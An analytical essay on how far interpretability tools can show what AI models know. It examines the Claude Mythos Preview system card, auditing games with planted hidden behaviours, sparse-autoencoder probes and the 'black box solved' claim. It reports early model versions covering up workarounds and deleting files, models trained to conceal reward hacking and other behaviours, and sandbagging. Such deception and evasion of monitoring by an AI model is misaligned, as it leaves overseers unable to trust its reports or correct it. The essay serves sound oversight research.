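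The system card interpreted the absence of a relevant feature differently in a session where the model deleted a test file. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about a tenth of the tokens, but the researchers found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected that the autoencoder was too limited to have learned one. That may well be right, and the search may well have been accidental. But if researchers can fail to find a feature because the autoencoder never learned it, then not finding one is weak evidence of innocence.

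### How far the tools agree

Anthropic's case is stronger where the features and the verbalizer agree. While the model ran the commands that removed traces of its workaround, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The model's comment in the code gave a more innocent reason, to keep later file comparisons clean.

The researchers trained the two tools in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence for the interpretation they share. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because both tools read activity from the same model processing the same text. If that activity mainly reflects the text's subject, both tools will pick that up. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it may have produced "cleanup to avoid detection" because that is a likely guess from the code, one many people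 would make.

The researchers built a separate probe for whether the model represents a situation as a test, and found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's judgments. The card then presents four examples that both tools flagged. This is a reasonable way to find the most convincing cases, but it gives readers little sense of how often the tools' results differ.

### What steering showed about the labels

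Some of the best evidence in the card comes from interventions. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, the researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the harmful step. They then had the model continue each session many times while they added different patterns to its activity.

Steering with patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did patterns for traits such as caution and perfectionism. In sessions without steering, activity in the calm patterns also tended to be higher before a destructive action than before a harmless pause for thought. The steering and observational results are consistent, which makes them much better evidence than a label. They also show that labels can be a misleading guide to danger,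 since someone choosing emotions to monitor would probably have picked paranoia and left out "relaxed".

The effects of a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" matched its label even less. In the credentials session, amplifying it strongly made the model less likely to keep searching, because the model began to refuse the task. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour, but stronger amplification reduced it.

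Anthropic suggests that such features carry both the idea of the forbidden action and a sense that it is bad. Weak activity may evoke the idea, while strong activity triggers refusal. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion patterns most similar to the risky-code feature were all negative and intense. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but their similarity to the feature was only 0.13 out of a possible 1.

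If the explanation is right, a feature that is active during a bad action may make the action more or less likely. A company that removed the "unsafe code" feature to make a model safer could remove part of what makes it refuse.

The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, so a label checked on one version of a model may mislead researchers about the next. Anthropic ran these analyses on several early versions and cautions that the behaviour shown may not be typical of the final model.

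The card reports no steering of the concealment or manipulation features for the two cover-ups, so the evidence about the cover-ups from inside the model is association on Pearl's scale. In two sessions, the model seemed to reason silently about a grader, and Anthropic states that it did not test whether this affected the output.

### From "features associated with" to "knew"

The card was the source of many news stories. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* is one of the more detailed, and it shows how the wording changed:

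| Where | Wording | About |
|---|---|---|
| Card, detailed analysis | No "clear evidence that the model knew" its actions were wrong | The search for credentials |
| Card, list of key findings | The model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such" | Unwanted behaviour in general |
| Card, opening of the alignment section | Early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive" | The cover-ups |
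| Transformer, article text | Tools "suggest the model knew exactly what it was doing" | The leaked answer |
| Transformer, headline | The model "knows when it's breaking the rules" | Claude Mythos |

The rows describe different incidents, so they don't contradict one another. But the inference from active features to awareness was already in a single sentence of the card before any journalist saw it. The article's text kept several of Anthropic's qualifications, including that the cover-ups were extremely rare and seemed to involve only early versions, but the headline omitted them all.

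Something similar happened with a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which was active when the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead. Anthropic wrote that the model "internally represents" ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. The Transformer article described this as an action that the model "perceived as shameful". The article also says that a user forgot to supply the deletion tool, but according to the card, it was missing because of a bug in a training exercise.

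Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warns that its emotion probes pick up emotion concepts belonging to any character in the text, including the user and fictional people. The guilt feature comes from the autoencoder, not from those probes, but its label, even if accurate, also doesn't establish whose guilt the activity represents.

The phrase "aware their actions were deceptive" specifies what information the model had, which the features leave uncertain. The steering experiments provide some support for a weaker claim, that the model has information about a rule and can use it, because amplifying the risky-code feature led to refusals. "Aware" could be defended as engineering shorthand for this weaker claim, just as a thermostat's designer might say that it "knows" the room is cold without meaning that it has beliefs. Anthropic was more careful with the word "reckless", adding a note that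 it generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning, but included no such note for "aware".

In the case of the leaked answer, the model's written reasoning about how not to look suspicious is good evidence of deliberate concealment, so I would not call the claim false. It becomes an overclaim when extended to cases where the text is ambiguous and only the features point to deception.

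A summary can keep the original wording without getting longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools "surfaced features related to concealment", which is what the researchers observed.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. To look for such recognition, Anthropic took transcripts of simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour and removed those that mentioned testing. The researchers then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns and graded whether its description indicated that the model thought it was being tested.

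The card's summary puts the result at about 29 percent of transcripts, but the rate depends heavily on what one counts:

| Unit | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Single turns | 7.6% |
| Separate conversations | 28.7% |
| Full investigations, which can contain several conversations | More than half |

Longer records give the verbalizer more chances to mention a test. Anthropic adds that some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly, which may inflate the last figure. (The figure for single turns also includes a minority in which the model mentioned the test in writing.)

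This time the researchers ran a control. In 465 real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of test awareness, so at most 1.5 percent of sessions contained one. Signs of awareness were therefore at least 19 times as common in test conversations as in real sessions, which makes them far more selective for tests than Broca's area was for language.

The comparison shows that the verbalizer's descriptions are a good sign that a transcript comes from a test, but not whether the model thought it was being tested. Weiskopf drew much the same distinction for brain scans. The tests included a fictional darknet marketplace and an invented credit union, which are unlike most coding sessions. The descriptions may simply reflect how contrived these scenarios are, which a human reader might also notice. Anthropic acknowledges that real sessions with higher stakes might also produce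 more spurious signs of awareness.

80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) says that the model "knows when it's being tested". Even if every sign of this awareness was genuine, only 29 percent of the test conversations contained any. Transformer wrote more cautiously that the model "suspected" it was being tested, but added that it seemed to show more test awareness than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The 29 percent figure can't support that comparison, because Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models.

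Anthropic took the 29 percent rate partly as reassurance, though others treated it as alarming. Along with its other evidence, Anthropic considered the rate low enough to believe that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme cases. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how often the verbalizer misses awareness, which researchers cannot determine from the coding sessions. The scenarios in which the model was openly told it was being tested might have helped them estimate this, since they could have checked how often the verbalizer detected awareness there.

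Anthropic also tested what happens when an early version of the model is less able to represent a situation as a test. The researchers suppressed patterns associated with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when watched. As a control, they suppressed patterns unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. This is a good design because any steering might disturb a model.

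Suppressing the test-related patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Deception of users rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. The experiment is evidence that the model's good behaviour did not depend mainly on these patterns, though the model may have other ways of recognising a test.

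### What the evidence decided

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. Commentators gave the same reason. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers exploits for essentially all the world's software, and the publication Transformer wrote that the alignment concerns were not the cause.

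Evidence from inside the model played a small part in an earlier decision about whether to let Anthropic's staff use it widely as an agent. The company held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests, one of them on a version of the model whose awareness of being tested had been suppressed. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and internal use began on February 24. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring.

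In the risk update, Anthropic formally rated the risk from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". To reach this rating, it considered how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely Anthropic's own monitoring and security were to stop an attempt. The first judgment drew on behavioural tests, real internal use, checks on training data, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model could act covertly.

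The rating rose even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Mythos Preview was more capable, worked with less supervision, and sometimes forced its way past obstacles.

The update's overall alignment assessment does not use the features labelled "concealment" and "strategic manipulation". It does include the cover-ups, for which Anthropic relies on its automated monitoring of transcripts. That monitoring found such dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002 percent of the model's responses. The feature labels were prominent in the coverage but apparently had little influence on the rating.

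The steering experiment was the evidence from inside the model that had some influence on Anthropic's assessment, and its results were reassuring. Anthropic lists real internal use as its main protection against being misled by a model that recognises tests, followed by steering. It admits that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose hidden misalignment, and that it did not use steering in its most realistic tests.

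The update's overall alignment assessment omits these reservations and reports that steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior". The wording is defensible, because the update is about sabotage by the model and most of the increase involved misuse by people. But someone who read only that sentence would not learn that misaligned behaviour had increased. This kind of overclaim is easier to miss than a headline about a scheming model, and more likely to affect a decision, because it makes a safety assessment look firmer than it is.

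Anthropic did narrow another reassuring claim. In the original April 7 version of the update, the company said it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it limited that statement to the kinds of alignment failure it had already identified in Mythos Preview.

A post by Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, also examines how reliable Anthropic's assessment was. It quotes the conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", but the sentence quoting it omits Anthropic's qualifier, "with moderate confidence". The post argues that current assessments are not critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Confidence that the model won't cause one therefore rests mostly on this prior belief rather than on the assessment.

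In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Investigators can establish what happened in an incident without determining what a feature label means.

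## Whether internal tools help auditors find planted problems

Nobody can check whether Anthropic interpreted the Mythos features correctly, because nobody knows by other means whether the model was "aware" of deceiving anyone. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting a flaw themselves. In an auditing game, they train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it.

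It matters that the auditors don't know the secret, because someone who does can usually find a feature label that seems to point to it. An auditor who doesn't know has to pick that label out from thousands. A fair test compares this auditor with one who knows equally little and has everything except the tool, since many flaws show up in ordinary conversation. Label scores don't provide this comparison, and even features in networks with random weights can score highly.

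### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

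Some of the techniques in that exercise needed no access to the model's internals. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, but auditors can make it write the user's next message or continue plain text outside any conversation. It may then reveal things it has learned to hide as the assistant.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the teams were typical of all possible auditors of this one model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent. The count also doesn't show which tools helped, because a team with several tools could have succeeded with any of them. The same people can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

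In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of a game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Sheshadri and colleagues report that seeing only the models' outputs was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. Internal tools could help here because a wrong answer from a sandbagging model can look exactly like one from a model that doesn't know the answer.

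### Fifty-six models, fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run many more audits. The agent can start each audit with no memory of the answer. They planted behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others are much rarer, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

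The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which testers had observed it. At first the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker version of this training used only example answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stronger version also penalized answers that did. With 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two versions of this training, there are 56 models.

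The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an extra tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The study ran 16 audits for each model and set-up, more than 11,000 in total.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
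|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Has the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| User messages with a helper | Has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Supplies the first words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Provides test conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
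| Honesty steering | Adds a pattern computed from honest and dishonest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely with text, and each has a helper model write a varied batch of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Five of the tools used the model's internal activity: two forms of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and an activation oracle. The logit lens treats the activity at a middle layer as if it were the final layer's and lists the words it would produce. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 percent to an average of 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they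 lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

Sparse autoencoders helped strikingly with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16. But other tools worked better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with the activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools.

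The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on these was 22.2 percent. The agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and the best tool improved on chat by only 2.1 points.

### Good evidence that the agent wasted

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder turned up a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The label is close to the secret, but its relevance is obvious only to someone who already knows what the model was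 doing.

The gap also appears with external tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The Petri transcripts helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the agent caught models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but it caught models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target model about a third as often, and many used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

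Honesty steering hindered the audits. The researchers computed the steering direction by comparing the models' activity on honest and dishonest answers, so the name "honesty" fits how it was derived. But adding it to the models' activity often made them admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed up on these admissions. A developer who assumed from the name that steered answers were truthful would have believed the false confessions.

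Better auditors may narrow the gap. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5 and might recognise a clue that it missed.

The success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and up to nine of the agent's ten guesses could be wrong without penalty. An agent under the same instructions would also submit ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour. Before relying on such an audit, a developer would need to know how often it reports a planted behaviour in a model that has none, just as the court in the Semrau case needed to know how often the lie detector wrongly classified honest people as lying.

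### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A year before AuditBench, two teams tested sparse autoencoders on the simpler task of detecting a known property in a model's activity. If an autoencoder separates a model's activity into real concepts, a probe that reads a few of its features should need less data than one that reads the raw activity, and should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

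Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. For each feature $i$, they measured how much its average activity differed between the two kinds of example:

$$d_i=\left|\,\text{average of } z_i \text{ when the answer is yes}-\text{average of } z_i \text{ when it is no}\,\right|$$

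They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a probe on them. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated the choice an engineer would face. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another, which avoids the circular selection that inflated correlations in brain imaging. They did this both with ordinary methods alone and with autoencoder probes added. With the probes added, the procedure picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The autoencoder probes didn't help when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other, and they did no better than a plain probe when some training labels were wrong.

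For eight tasks, the researchers also tested the probes on unfamiliar data, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Plain probes generally did better than autoencoder probes here too. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the autoencoder probe used a feature labeled as relating to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the probe's score on unfamiliar data by 0.024. The labels helped explain what had gone wrong, but the plain probe would have been the better choice.

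Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on detecting harmful user requests, a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on requests that used some jailbreaks and tested them on requests that used others. To make the task harder, they added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding passage in capital letters.

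| Probe | On familiar data | On unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe on all the activity | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor, even on the training examples | Much worse than a plain probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A plain probe also did worse on unfamiliar data when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the probe needed. Smith and colleagues didn't know whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or the autoencoder failed to find it. Either way, a company that monitored a feature labelled "harmful request" would probably miss requests that a much cheaper probe would catch.

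The autoencoder did help the team notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, for instance that more prompts in one set ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which may have kept the plain probes from relying on them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such faults about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

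After these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described a broader change from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Both comparisons gave the probes labelled examples of what to look for. An auditor searching for an unknown flaw has no such examples, so a ready-made list of features ought to be more useful there. Smith and colleagues still saw promise in autoencoders for auditing and for investigating unexplained failures. AuditBench tested autoencoders for auditing and found little benefit, but Goodfire had trained the autoencoder it used on the original Llama model, before anyone planted the hidden behaviours, so it could not have learned features specific to them.

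### Descriptions in place of feature lists

Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic. One copy turns a piece of activity into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. As with a sparse autoencoder, this objective does not directly reward true descriptions.

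The researchers tested the tool in an automated audit of one deliberately misaligned model. Agents with it did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is useful because the training data can contain the answer in plain words, and an outside auditor may not have access to it.

AuditBench gives some reason to think that descriptions work better than feature lists. Activation oracles, which also answer in sentences, were among the best internal tools in that benchmark and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But AuditBench also showed that a tool's success depends heavily on how researchers trained the target model, so success on a single misaligned model is limited evidence of how a tool would do on others. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the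 findings with other methods. There was no known list of the model's problems to compare against, so those checks could support what the tool found but not reveal everything it missed.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually plant one by training a model intensively on a narrow topic, which can leave traces in the model's internal activity even when it processes unrelated text. An auditor who has the original model can run both versions on ordinary web pages, subtract one's activity from the other's, and translate the difference into words, which sometimes reveal the topic of the extra training. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

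Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find, because narrow training can damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to recommend buying a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. That would make an auditor's job harder, but it has little to do with how a capable model might hide something.

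Wang and colleagues restored much of the general ability of 80 of these models by retraining them with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose ability recovered most. Changes in the models' general quality accounted for an extra 25 percent of the variation in how much the lens improved. In another set of 19 models, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. A researcher who tested the lens only on the damaged models could have underrated it, though neither result proves that damage makes the lens fail.

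They suggest reducing the damage by averaging the retrained model's weights with the original's:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

At $q=1$ the model has the full planted behaviour, and at $q=0$ it has none. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps the behaviour and most of the original model's abilities. Wang and colleagues also planted more realistic flaws, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because a patient is a woman, a bias that a medical model could plausibly learn from its training data.

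Even a realistic planted flaw is one that somebody thought of. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench can be described in a sentence, and the judge knew what a right answer looked like. A natural flaw might be a combination of tendencies that nobody has named. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour, also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

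Nobody knows how often an audit would miss a flaw that arose naturally. Text completion with a helper, the best tool in AuditBench, missed 42 percent of planted behaviours overall, but only 13 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On the hardest models, the average set-up missed 78 percent. If auditors examine a new model and find nothing, they can't tell which of these miss rates applies, if any.

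Jordan Taylor of AISI gave a more hopeful personal view in May 2026 that auditors can usually find hidden goals researchers designed into a model, using internal tools or prefilling, as long as the model is aware of those goals. But Taylor added that auditors might be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is to come. "Usually" is too optimistic for the hardest models in AuditBench, although a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have done better on them.

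### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Developers currently rely heavily on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning before it acts, but that source is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that, because alignment is not solved, it is increasingly important that people can track what AI agents do and work out what happened in an incident.

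Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's models show the same trend, with Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on the long-term goal of understanding models completely. It now puts more effort into present-day safety work, including ways to detect misbehaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal.

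This increases the need for internal tools without making them more accurate. It could also tempt developers to trust a feature label because they have no better evidence. Lindsey considers it urgent to evaluate the new monitors as well as to improve and deploy them.

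## The claim to legislators that the black box problem was solved

In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden in an open letter that researchers had solved the problem of seeing inside AI models. The letter was about Biden's new executive order on AI, which the firm feared would restrict open-source models (models that anyone can download and modify). The firm used the same words in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models.

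A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose reasoning they can't. Andreessen Horowitz noted that supporters of AI safety rules often describe AI models as black boxes. It then wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and concluded that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* also argued that open models let academics do research they otherwise couldn't afford, and that overbearing rules could hand leadership in AI to China. People can reasonably disagree about those judgments, but the black box sentence was a factual claim. It was also a response to an awkward objection to open models, which is that a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so it ought to know beforehand what the model might do.

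The firm was writing about the logic behind a model's conclusions. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can read every weight, so in that sense it was never a black box, but nobody can read the logic off billions of numbers. Even fully understanding that logic wouldn't ensure a model's integrity, since someone who downloads the model could still retrain it to do harm.

### The research behind "resolved"

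The sentence cites no research. The most likely candidate is *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic had published the month before. Its readable features came from a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. By comparison, the largest version of Llama 2, the open model family that Meta had released that summer, has 80 layers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, people were optimistic after such early successes, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field. Investors were paying for what researchers might find in bigger models. Anthropic did not publish features from a commercial model until May 2024, six months after the letter.

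Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. *Lies and deception* (2024), a Transformer article written with the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability lead called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024) said that no AI researcher would support the claim. In *AI #46*, the blogger thezvi described it as lying to the House of Lords.

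Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, retracted the claim, but Transformer and Lovely found it still pinned to his Twitter timeline several months afterwards. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter, also accepted that the claim was false and said he hadn't proofread the letter.

Transformer and Lovely call the claim a lie. For it to be a lie, the people making it must have known it was false, but Carmack's account suggests that at least one signatory hadn't checked. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed. Biden's staff could reasonably have taken names like these as a sign that experts stood behind every sentence.

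### What the Lords and the Senate made of it

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. The report drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence, so Andreessen Horowitz's sentence was a small part of what the committee received. Its first paragraph mentions people who worry that "we are building machines that will one day far outstrip our comprehension". UK Parliament's summary for the public, *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), repeats the worry. The committee attributed the worry to others and did not endorse it, but it would have had little reason to begin there if it had been persuaded that the black box problem was solved.

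Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, took a position on open source close to the firm's. According to Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* (2024), she said that the government must not take sides between open and closed technology. In a later debate, covered in Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*, she warned against policies that limit open-source development or shut out smaller companies. This overlap is poor evidence of the firm's influence, because open source had many other advocates, and someone can support it for the sake of competition without believing that anybody understands how the models reason.

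American senators didn't treat the problem as solved either. In their 2024 roadmap for AI policy, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, they wrote that black boxes raise questions about whether companies are obeying existing laws, particularly laws that require a clear understanding of how an automated system works.

### Whether researchers share the blame

In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that Anthropic had oversold its interpretability research, and that its publicity seemed to have contributed to the claim that the black box problem was solved. He was beginning to suspect the company of "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look responsible without making its models safer.

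Several readers objected. One pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had regularly said how much remained to be done, and argued that the error was therefore Andreessen Horowitz's. Casper accepted that the researchers had said so, but thought it somewhat reasonable to ask scientists to write defensively, with hostile readers in mind.

Casper gave "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" as an example of wording that could mislead. That line comes from the paper Anthropic had published that same day in May 2024, so it can't have misled anyone the previous November. The 2023 paper was openly about a one-layer model. Casper's advice is still sensible, because legislators seldom read the papers and some summaries are much easier for a lobbyist to exaggerate than others.

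### Amodei's opposite message

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to act because nobody understood the models. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't know how their models work, and that they are right to be. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found roughly 3 percent or less of the concepts in Sonnet.

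Amodei's long-term aim was an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He bet strongly that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

He did not want governments to require such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. Instead he asked for a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also asked for export controls on chips to China, arguing that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability working before building the most powerful systems.

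The second request doesn't fit Amodei's own timetable very well. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Even a two-year delay would move that to 2029 at the latest, but he was betting that interpretability would mature five to ten years after the essay, in 2030 to 2035. The lead would be long enough only if interpretability matured faster than that, or if powerful AI arrived later than he feared. Export controls may be justified for other reasons, and Amodei had supported them for such reasons long before this essay.

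The essay is far more accurate than the letter to Biden about what researchers knew, but some of its wording is also loose. Amodei wrote that a year earlier researchers couldn't "trace the thoughts of a neural network" and that now they could. In his main example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and researchers could follow its activity from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". He acknowledged that they had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and that there were probably millions.

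Amodei also suggested that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people in real use because researchers couldn't catch the models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. A year later, Anthropic found cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the clearest evidence was what the model had written and done.

### What an MRI can diagnose

The comparison with MRI conflates two uses of the same machine. A hospital scan for a tumour or a torn ligament shows anatomy. Doctors trust it because they have compared many scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found, so they know roughly how often a scan misses a tumour and how often it shows one that isn't there. Amodei had this kind of scan in mind when he described a doctor who diagnoses a disease, prescribes a drug and scans the patient again.

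But looking for a tendency to lie is more like using functional MRI to study thoughts and feelings than using a hospital scan to find a tumour, and functional MRI's record there is much less reassuring. The Tennessee court excluded Semrau's scans partly because nobody knew their real-world error rate. A politician who hears "MRI for AI" will probably picture the hospital scan.

AI researchers can examine and rerun a model in ways that neuroscientists can't with a brain, which makes it much easier to find out what a component does. But they still need to measure how often their conclusions are wrong, and so far they have done that mostly on models with planted problems.

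A clean second scan means less if the first scan guided the treatment. A company that keeps retraining a model until its scan looks clean may remove the problem, or it may remove only the signs that the scan can detect. The same risk doesn't arise with a tumour, which doesn't change its appearance because a doctor is looking for it.

### How much to invest in interpretability

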